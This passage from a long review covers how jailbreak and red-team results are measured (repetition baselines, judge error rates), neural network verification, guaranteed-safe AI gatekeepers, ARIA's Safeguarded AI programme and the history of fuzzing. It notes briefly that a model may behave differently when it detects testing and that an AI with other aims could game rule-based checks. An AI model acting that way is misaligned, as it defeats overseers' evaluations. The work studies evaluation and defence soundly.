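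Many published attacks have also not been compared with simply repeating the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, with about 50 attempts each. On this model, the best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness came from repetition. Schloegel and colleagues found similar missing baselines in fuzzing papers.

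Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. An answer to an allowed request raises the attack success rate without revealing a fault in the model.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) objects that the usual success rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole query budget, and proposes giving less credit to successes that took more queries. The solution from He et al., reporting the success rate at every budget, seems better because nobody has to choose how much to discount slower successes. Readers can then look up the rate for the budget they think a real attacker would have.

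### How judges distort the results

A judge that looks fairly accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, consider one that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies. Suppose 5% of attempts really succeed:

- Of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the judge flags 45 of them.
- The other 950 fail, but the judge flags 285 of those too.
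- It therefore raises 330 alarms, of which 45, or 14%, are real.

The reported attack success rate would be 33% when the true rate is 5%. If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Let *c* be the share of real successes the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless replies it flags. The true rate is then

(reported rate − f) / (c − f) = (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05.

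When successes are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in estimating *f*. If testers had estimated *f* as 28% instead of 30%, the formula would have given 8.1%, and with 32% it would have given 1.7%.

A second judge can filter the first one's alarms. If it catches 85% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, about 38 real alarms and 29 false ones remain, so 57% are real. However, the two judges together miss 12 of the 50 successes, up from 5 with the first judge alone. The calculation assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same model may fail on the same replies, and then the second judge adds little. Engineers who hoped to vote among several versions of a program had the same problem.

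These error rates are illustrative. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured real ones by applying eight automated judges to identical replies. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 replies from two Llama models by hand and counted 48 successes, a rate of 4.6%. Four of the judges compare with those labels as follows:

| Judge | Labelled successes caught (of 48) | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
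|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

All four judges wrongly flagged less than 5% of the harmless replies, far below the 30% in the example. But a poor judge can still produce a plausible total, as OpenAI Moderation did. Its reported success rate of 5.6% was close to the human figure because its 45 false alarms roughly offset the 35 successes it missed. It missed fake news because it has no category for misinformation, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

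Even a low false alarm rate is a problem when successful attacks are rarer than false alarms. In Biroli's experiments, a judge called Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of replies, but a human audit found that only 14% of the flagged replies were harmful. The judge had wrongly flagged less than 4% of all replies. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of replies, and 79% of those were harmful.

Judges can also reverse the ranking of two models. In Wan and colleagues' test, human labels gave Llama 2 and Llama 3 nearly equal success rates, 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher rate, 4.4% to 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% to 3.5%. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons. These errors can occur even when a judge is equally accurate on both models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues,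 two models each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. Its labels give failure rates of 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second.

Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. A judge that looks only for refusals counts an obvious joke as fake news, but one that checks whether the reply could plausibly hurt anyone does not. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the success rate for one set of replies was 100% when checked only for refusals, 50% when judged by a language model, and 42% in an informal manual review. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

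Some errors can make a model look safer than it is. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record an attempt as a failed attack when the judge couldn't evaluate it, for example because the provider had blocked the reply. The blocked replies may be the ones in which the attack was working. Testers should therefore report unevaluated attempts separately, as unknown results.

### What stands in for code coverage

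In ordinary software, fuzzers tend to find more bugs as they cover more code, according to research that *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites. Researchers proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. When Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs for image classifiers to increase neuron coverage, they detected fewer defects and the inputs were less natural. One reason to expect little from the measure is that it records whether each neuron was ever active, not which neurons were active together. Line coverage misses the midpoint bug for a similar reason.

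Red teams more often count topics or types of attack. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, divided failures into six categories, such as leaking data and misusing tools, and built an automated search that had to find failures across them. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 confirmed failures, spread across all six categories. With the same number of queries, three human experts found 12, an existing automated attack found 23 and random prompts found 5. When the researchers removed that requirement, the search still found 44 failures, but in only two categories. Counting categories helps stop a search from finding the same kind of failure repeatedly.

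Category coverage is much less useful for deciding when to stop. One failure in each category is enough for full coverage, after which the measure can't guide the search any further. Raising the limit on the number of prompts from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of failures found from 47 to 49, and removing the limit increased it to 52, while coverage stayed at six out of six categories.

Wei and colleagues also count a category as covered only if the search finds a failure in it. A perfectly safe model would therefore have zero coverage however long anyone tested it, whereas a fuzzer can cover all of a correct program's code without finding a bug. A laboratory with a clean result would need to count the topics and attack types the red team tried, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Even then, a clean result is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested, because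 it may behave differently in real use.

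## Proofs about neural networks

Neural network verification covers every input in a region, including inputs that no red team would think to try. Someone must first define the region and the forbidden outputs in numbers, which is fairly easy for the speeds and distances of two aircraft but much harder for a conversation.

### How a verifier covers every input

A neural network *f* takes a list of numbers and calculates another. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition of the problem. For a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unsafe outputs, the verifier must show that

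f(x) is not in S, for every x in X.

For an image classifier, *X* might be the set of pictures close to a given photograph, and *S* the set of outputs that give a different label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. If each value can go up one brightness step, go down one or stay the same, *X* contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures.

A network with a single input shows how this works. Its output is

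y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is one artificial neuron. Suppose *x* can be anything between −1 and 1, and the specification says that *y* must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum, *y*, which is correct but too wide to prove the specification. *y* is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. The calculated range is wider because the method treats the two neurons separately, which allows a sum of 2 even though *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

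Splitting the range of *x* at zero completes the proof. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is always 0, and *y* again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every permitted input, so these limits always hold.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The *x* cancels when we add the two lines, which leaves an upper limit of exactly 1. Most leading verifiers use straight-line bounds of this kind. In a deep network, though, the lines are only approximate and the errors build up from layer to layer, so verifiers combine bounding with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound:

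1. Calculate bounds for the whole region. If they rule out every unsafe output, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, much as a fuzzer would. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the matter, split the region in two, often by picking a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and treating the two cases separately.
4. Repeat this for each part until none is left or time runs out.

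In the tiny network, one split decides both neurons. In general, each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers finish only because a good bound often settles a huge number of cases at once.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so a verifier that was fast on all networks could also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult puzzles. One benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, illustrates this connection with small networks built from logical formulas of up to 100 true-or-false variables. Each network can produce a certain output only if some combination of true and false values satisfies its formula.

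### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Katz and colleagues published their proof along with a verifier called Reluplex. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, to networks with ReLUs, and put off splitting a neuron into its two cases for as long as possible. They tried it on 45 networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. One property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

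Each of these networks has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set in training. Ladner and colleagues report that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about the same networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

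The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams for 2025, and 11 teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a great deal between benchmarks:

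| Networks | Parameters in the largest | Average time limit | Questions α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

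A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner settled every question about it. Some of those questions let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons fixed on or off. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the questions. For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, they removed questions that a basic method could already answer with a proof.

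The results of one entrant, SuperSimple, show how much splitting contributes. It runs a standard attack, then calculates linear bounds without splitting. On the largest benchmark, safeNLP, it found as many counterexamples as the winner. On the other benchmarks combined, it found 66% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 24% as many proofs. Relatively simple methods can therefore find many of the failures in these benchmarks, but proving that there are none usually requires branch and bound.

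Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, whereas ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the label would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to two brightness steps. A network trained to withstand eight steps labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5%.

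### Randomized smoothing

A statistical method gives guarantees for larger image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the classifier on each copy and return the most common label. After a slight change to the picture, the distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the original one, so the vote can't change abruptly, however erratic the classifier is.

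The size of the guarantee follows from the vote. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would receive the winning label, where *p* is more than half. The label then stays the same for every picture within a distance of

R = σ · z(p),

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share *p* of a bell curve lies below. For *p* = 84%, z(p) is about 1, and for *p* = 97.7% it is about 2.

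Nobody knows *p* exactly, so it has to be estimated from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, then by the rule of three *p* is at least 99.997% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 4.0*σ*. A million copies with the same label would extend the radius only to 4.5*σ*. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they could guarantee the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the test pictures. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. An attacker could put the whole 0.5 into one pixel value, or spread it evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical input, changing each by only a third of a brightness step.

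The method treats the classifier as a black box, so it works for networks far too complicated for branch and bound. However, the guarantee covers the voting procedure and not the original classifier, certifying each picture takes thousands of runs, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The method is also hard to apply to chatbots. Researchers can delete or replace random words instead of adding noise to pixels, but a guarantee against a few changed words offers little protection when an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

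### Verifiers that give wrong answers

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false statement proved. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but most claimed proofs have no equally simple check. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. When the right answer is unknown, the organisers accept a claimed proof unless a rival produces a valid counterexample.

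This rule can reward a mistake. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may be right, but it proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 classifiers, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark excludes questions for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so rivals had little chance of refuting a false claim. Its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

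Another tool, SobolBox, searches a region for violations and can report a property as proved when it finds none. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two wrong answers. That is a good record for a search, but these proofs are the same kind of evidence as a red-team exercise that found no failures.

To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. The organisers penalised the team's own verifier for one answer on it, and another tool, NeuralSAT, for eight. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties in total, but not all were for false proofs, because the count includes missing and invalid counterexamples. Another tool, Agate, had 955 penalties, partly because of a bug in how it wrote counterexamples to file.

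Some disagreements come from computer arithmetic. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but networks run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 again gives 0 instead of 1. Bentley's proof of binary search failed because of a similar mismatch between mathematical and machine integers.

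Earlier competitions allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so two tools could give opposite answers to the same question and both be marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

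Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the property-based testing tool Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". That seems too strong. If a proof shows that an output stays well below its limit, a small rounding error won't matter. But someone has to calculate the worst rounding error and check that the margin is larger.

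Verifiers are programs too, and AI models now write some of them. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, to write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 92% of the questions in the main track with no penalties. The lack of penalties is evidence from testing that Vibecheck is sound, but it doesn't prove it.

### Small transformers and frontier models

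The part of the competition closest to chatbot safety is safeNLP, which uses two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. A separate language model first helps to convert each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated many rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The classifiers give a wrong answer somewhere in 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

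It is hard to say what a counterexample or a proof means for real users. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the whole box, but a rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box. The conversion from words to numbers is one of the proof's assumptions, and the model that performs it is far larger than the classifier.

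In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower limits on their accuracy over all possible lists. The obvious proof is to run the model on every list. If the numbers go from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million lists of four, and each further position multiplies that by 64. A compact proof uses an understanding of how the model's weights find the largest number, so one calculation can cover many lists.

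The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the apparent noise left in the weights after the researchers had explained the useful patterns. They had to assume that its worst possible effects all occurred at once. The 0-to-2 bound in the tiny network is loose for the same reason. A larger model would have many more of these effects to add up.

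Researchers can also prove facts about parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds on attention, the operation that determines how much each word draws on the others, in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the version tested has 124 million parameters. The bounds hold for small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs and don't limit what the whole model might write.

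*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why proofs about all prompts are so much harder. A verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every permitted prompt, and there are far too many. Reading the weights may help, but only if the set of inputs has a structure the verifier can use. The set of pictures close to a photograph does, but the set of all prompts up to some length has no comparable structure that current methods can exploit.

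Developers could instead train a model whose output can change only gradually as its input changes, by limiting how much each layer can amplify a difference between inputs. But these limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers can at most double a difference, the limit for the whole network is a factor of about a billion. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, much tighter limits would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a model needs to carry out exact procedures.

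Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but the open model Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. Even if a verifier could handle a trillion parameters, a useful safety proof for a chatbot would have to cover an enormous variety of conversations, whereas the competition's questions mostly concern small changes to one input.

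### Proving the plan instead of the model

Some researchers want to avoid this gap by proving things about what an AI system produces. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the actions meet the specification according to the world model. In one version, an untrusted AI proposes a plan or a control program together with a proof. A much simpler program, called a gatekeeper, accepts the proposal only if the proof is correct, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI's parameters.

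A controller for a water tank must keep it from ever holding more than 100 litres. In the world model, between 0 and 2 litres flow in each second. The controller checks the level every second and opens a drain, which removes 3 litres a second, whenever the level is above 90. Starting from 90 litres or less, the tank can reach at most 92 before the drain opens, and then the level falls. This proves that the tank stays within its limit if the world model is accurate. If a storm brings in 5 litres a second, the tank overflows even though every step of the proof is correct.

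*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, makes a broader proposal to require proofs of safety for powerful AI and the machines it uses. Hatfield-Dodds considers one of their examples, a DNA synthesis machine that would require a proof that a requested sequence is safe for humans before making it. Biologists don't know what all human DNA does, let alone the effects of every new sequence, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

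Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. It might therefore be better to study the possible threats directly. We also don't have complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and even perfect rules would be useless to a prover without accurate data about the starting conditions. "Harm" also has no agreed unit of measurement, unlike a power grid's voltage.

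One reply is that the world model can predict a range that is certain to include the true outcome, as interval bounds do, instead of predicting the exact outcome. The tank's designers could allow for inflows of up to 5 litres a second, and the verifier would then correctly reject the controller. But with wide ranges, the verifier also rejects many safe plans. If a model of human biology used ranges wide enough to cover everything we don't know, the verifier could probably prove almost no DNA sequence safe.

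Another reply is that engineers already build reliable bridges from approximate rules, and a formal proof that a design follows those rules would let anyone check the design without trusting the designer. That is an advantage over expert opinion, but engineers wrote the rules for people who want the bridge to stay up. A capable AI with other aims could search for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses.

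Supporters also point out that a proof, unlike a set of random tests, covers every attack within its assumptions. This advantage is greatest where people can state those assumptions precisely, as in computer hardware and security software. Proofs about such software are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for this narrower purpose, to secure much of the infrastructure around AI without removing all risk.

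For AI agents, the specification is often the weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that AI translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have the correct form but often the wrong meaning. A verifier could then prove that an agent follows a rule nobody intended. In one experiment the review describes, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to agents completing tasks safely. Checking each action as it happens was the only approach already in commercial use, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

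Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but doubts that this can replace work on the safety of general AI models. Conventional software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A system that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask which action to take next and connect the answers to a robot. The proposed gatekeeper would partly address this by checking the actions too, but only if everyone with a powerful model used one.

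### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

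In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition for a team to develop the AI component. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. It later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems.

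In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the change. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Neither reason is that the physical world is too hard to model, but the programme now focuses on software, where the critics' objection is weakest.

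By late 2026, the programme had produced more theory and preparation than working systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and some of these projects have ended. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. None of the results ARIA highlights is an advanced AI system operating behind a gatekeeper.

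The programme runs until the end of 2027. In early December 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call and was accepting further applications. The funded teams will work in eight-week cycles, using AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate red team will attack each verified system.

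## Records of large fuzzing programmes and of flaws in deployed software

Since the late 1980s, researchers have recorded what fuzzing finds in software in everyday use. Benchmarks and competitions test tools on selected problems, whereas this software contains whatever flaws its developers left in it. The records cover far more code than any experiment, but they include only the flaws that somebody found.

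### Random characters and Unix utilities

Fuzzing began with an accident during a storm. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that one of them was working from home over a telephone line when the rain added stray characters to the typed commands. The noise was expected, but the crashes it caused in standard programs were surprising.

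For "An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities" (1990), Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So wrote a random character generator and fed its output, up to 100,000 characters at a time, to 88 utilities such as editors, compilers and mail programs. They counted a utility as failing if it crashed or hung, and didn't check whether its output was correct. On each of the six systems they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed. They thought formally verifying a whole set of utilities would be too much work, and offered random testing as a complement to verification that takes little effort.

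Barton Miller's group has repeated the test several times. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found failure rates of 15% to 43% on commercial Unix systems and 9% on Linux. Many of the bugs from the first study were still there. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore, 2006) reported that only 7% of the command-line utilities on MacOS crashed, but 22 of 30 graphical programs failed. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) reported higher failure rates of 12% on Linux, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD.

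This doesn't show that the utilities got worse, because the increase on Linux amounts to about two programs out of 74, the lists of utilities differed, and the largest inputs were a thousand times as long as in the first study. It is still a poor result for tools that had been free to download for three decades. Some of the bugs had been in the code for years, and regular use of the basic fuzzer could have caught them much earlier.

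The latest study in the series, *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), compares human-written and AI-written programs. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals. The researchers fuzzed both the original and new versions and traced every failure to its cause. The human-written versions had 19 bugs and the AI-written ones had five. Three of those five came from libraries that the human-written versions also used, and a fourth, an enormous calculation in the calculator `dc`, affected both versions. The fifth, a slow algorithm in the indexing program `ptx`, was the agents' own mistake.

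A crash detector doesn't detect missing features, however. The agents' version of `make`, a tool that builds other programs, passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 rounds of auditing by AI, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and fixing it took about another week. The agents' file transfer program avoided one crash by silently discarding any character outside the basic English set. Some of the gap between 19 bugs and five may therefore be due to missing features.

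### OSS-Fuzz

Google's OSS-Fuzz service, announced in December 2016, runs fuzzers continuously on widely used open-source software at no charge. Developers write a fuzz target, a small function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to their code. The service rebuilds the software as it changes, fuzzes it, removes duplicate crashes and files a report for each new bug. It later reruns the failing input to check the fix.

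*OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported that, after five months, the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day, covered 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs. Of these, 264 were potential vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. By May 2025, according to a copy of the service's project page on Ecosyste.ms, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

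*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) analysed 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects. Bugs were found a median of five days after they were introduced, and the median repair took another 5.3 days. Earlier research had put the median time from a vulnerability's introduction to its repair at 438 days. The comparison is too favourable to OSS-Fuzz, because most of the bugs it finds are not serious vulnerabilities. About half mainly allow someone to crash or stall the program. Only 2% let a program write outside its allotted memory, the kind of flaw that can allow an attacker to take control.

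Developers had not fixed 22% of the bugs when Ding and Le Goues collected the data. Just over half of the unfixed bugs were *flaky*, meaning that the same input triggers them only some of the time. Flaky bugs took a median of 34 days to find, compared with four for other bugs. Developers had left 86% of flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of other bugs, and took a median of 43 days to fix the remaining flaky ones.

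The five-day median describes bugs that arrive with new code. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* also covers the bugs fuzzers find when they first reach old code. It follows 878 OSS-Fuzz projects through about 1.12 million sessions, usually one a day. Fuzzers found a bug in 36% of the projects in the first session, 20% in the second and under 5% by the 26th. The share then stayed around 2.2% for more than 2,000 further sessions. At that rate, fuzzers would find a new bug in a typical project on about eight days a year.

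The curve probably has this shape because early sessions clear out the old bugs that the fuzzer can easily reach, while later ones mostly catch bugs that developers have added since. The study cites research by Zhu and colleagues that attributed 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing to recent code changes. If that is right, the steady 2.2% measures how fast programmers introduce new bugs, and we can infer little from it about how many old ones remain.

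The same data complicate the use of coverage as a guide. Coverage had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and fallen in 28%, compared with 21% and 18% of the sessions that found none. Coverage is a percentage, so it falls when developers add code that the fuzzer doesn't reach. Both rises and falls can therefore be signs of new code, which is where most new bugs are. Within a typical project, coverage had almost no correlation with the number of sessions. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, it declined steadily because the program kept growing while the fuzzer executed about the same number of lines.

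### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

People search for vulnerabilities in the hope of leaving fewer for attackers. In 2005, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that this works. When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and many users take months to install the update. Call the cost of the resulting attacks C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet instead, nobody suffers unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with some probability *p*. That attacker can exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and once the secret gets out, users face the public attacks as well. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected cost only if

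p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p* must be above 80%. But *p* will be far lower if a program has a huge number of flaws and people find only a few of them, because two searchers will then rarely find the same one. Rescorla fitted standard reliability models to records of discovered vulnerabilities and could not exclude a constant discovery rate, which would mean that the supply of flaws was practically unlimited. However, noisy data can fail to exclude a constant rate even when the true rate is falling.

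Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, had better data. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, through 15 versions over 7.5 years, and separated the original code from later additions. Of the vulnerabilities reported, 62% were in the original code, and people reported fewer of these over time. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a quicker decline that started sooner, which the 2006 study corrected with a larger data set. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the browser Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although today's developers don't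 necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

A falling number of reports could also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing them. The encryption library OpenSSL is an extreme case. In 2014, its developers learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers and had gone unfixed for two years. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, work on the project had tripled and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Judged by its vulnerability count, OpenSSL would have seemed to be getting worse just as people had begun to maintain it properly.

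Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given flaw. But it doesn't follow that any particular program has an endless supply of flaws, and people have proved many programs correct. Spring argues more convincingly that a program can acquire new vulnerabilities while its code stays the same, because a vulnerability is a breach of somebody's security policy, and policies change.

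The OpenBSD record is the best evidence in this dispute, and it supports the view that the flaws in unchanged code slowly run out. However, it cannot show whether flaws were gone or whether searchers at the time had no good way to find those that remained.

### What a new search method does to a clean record

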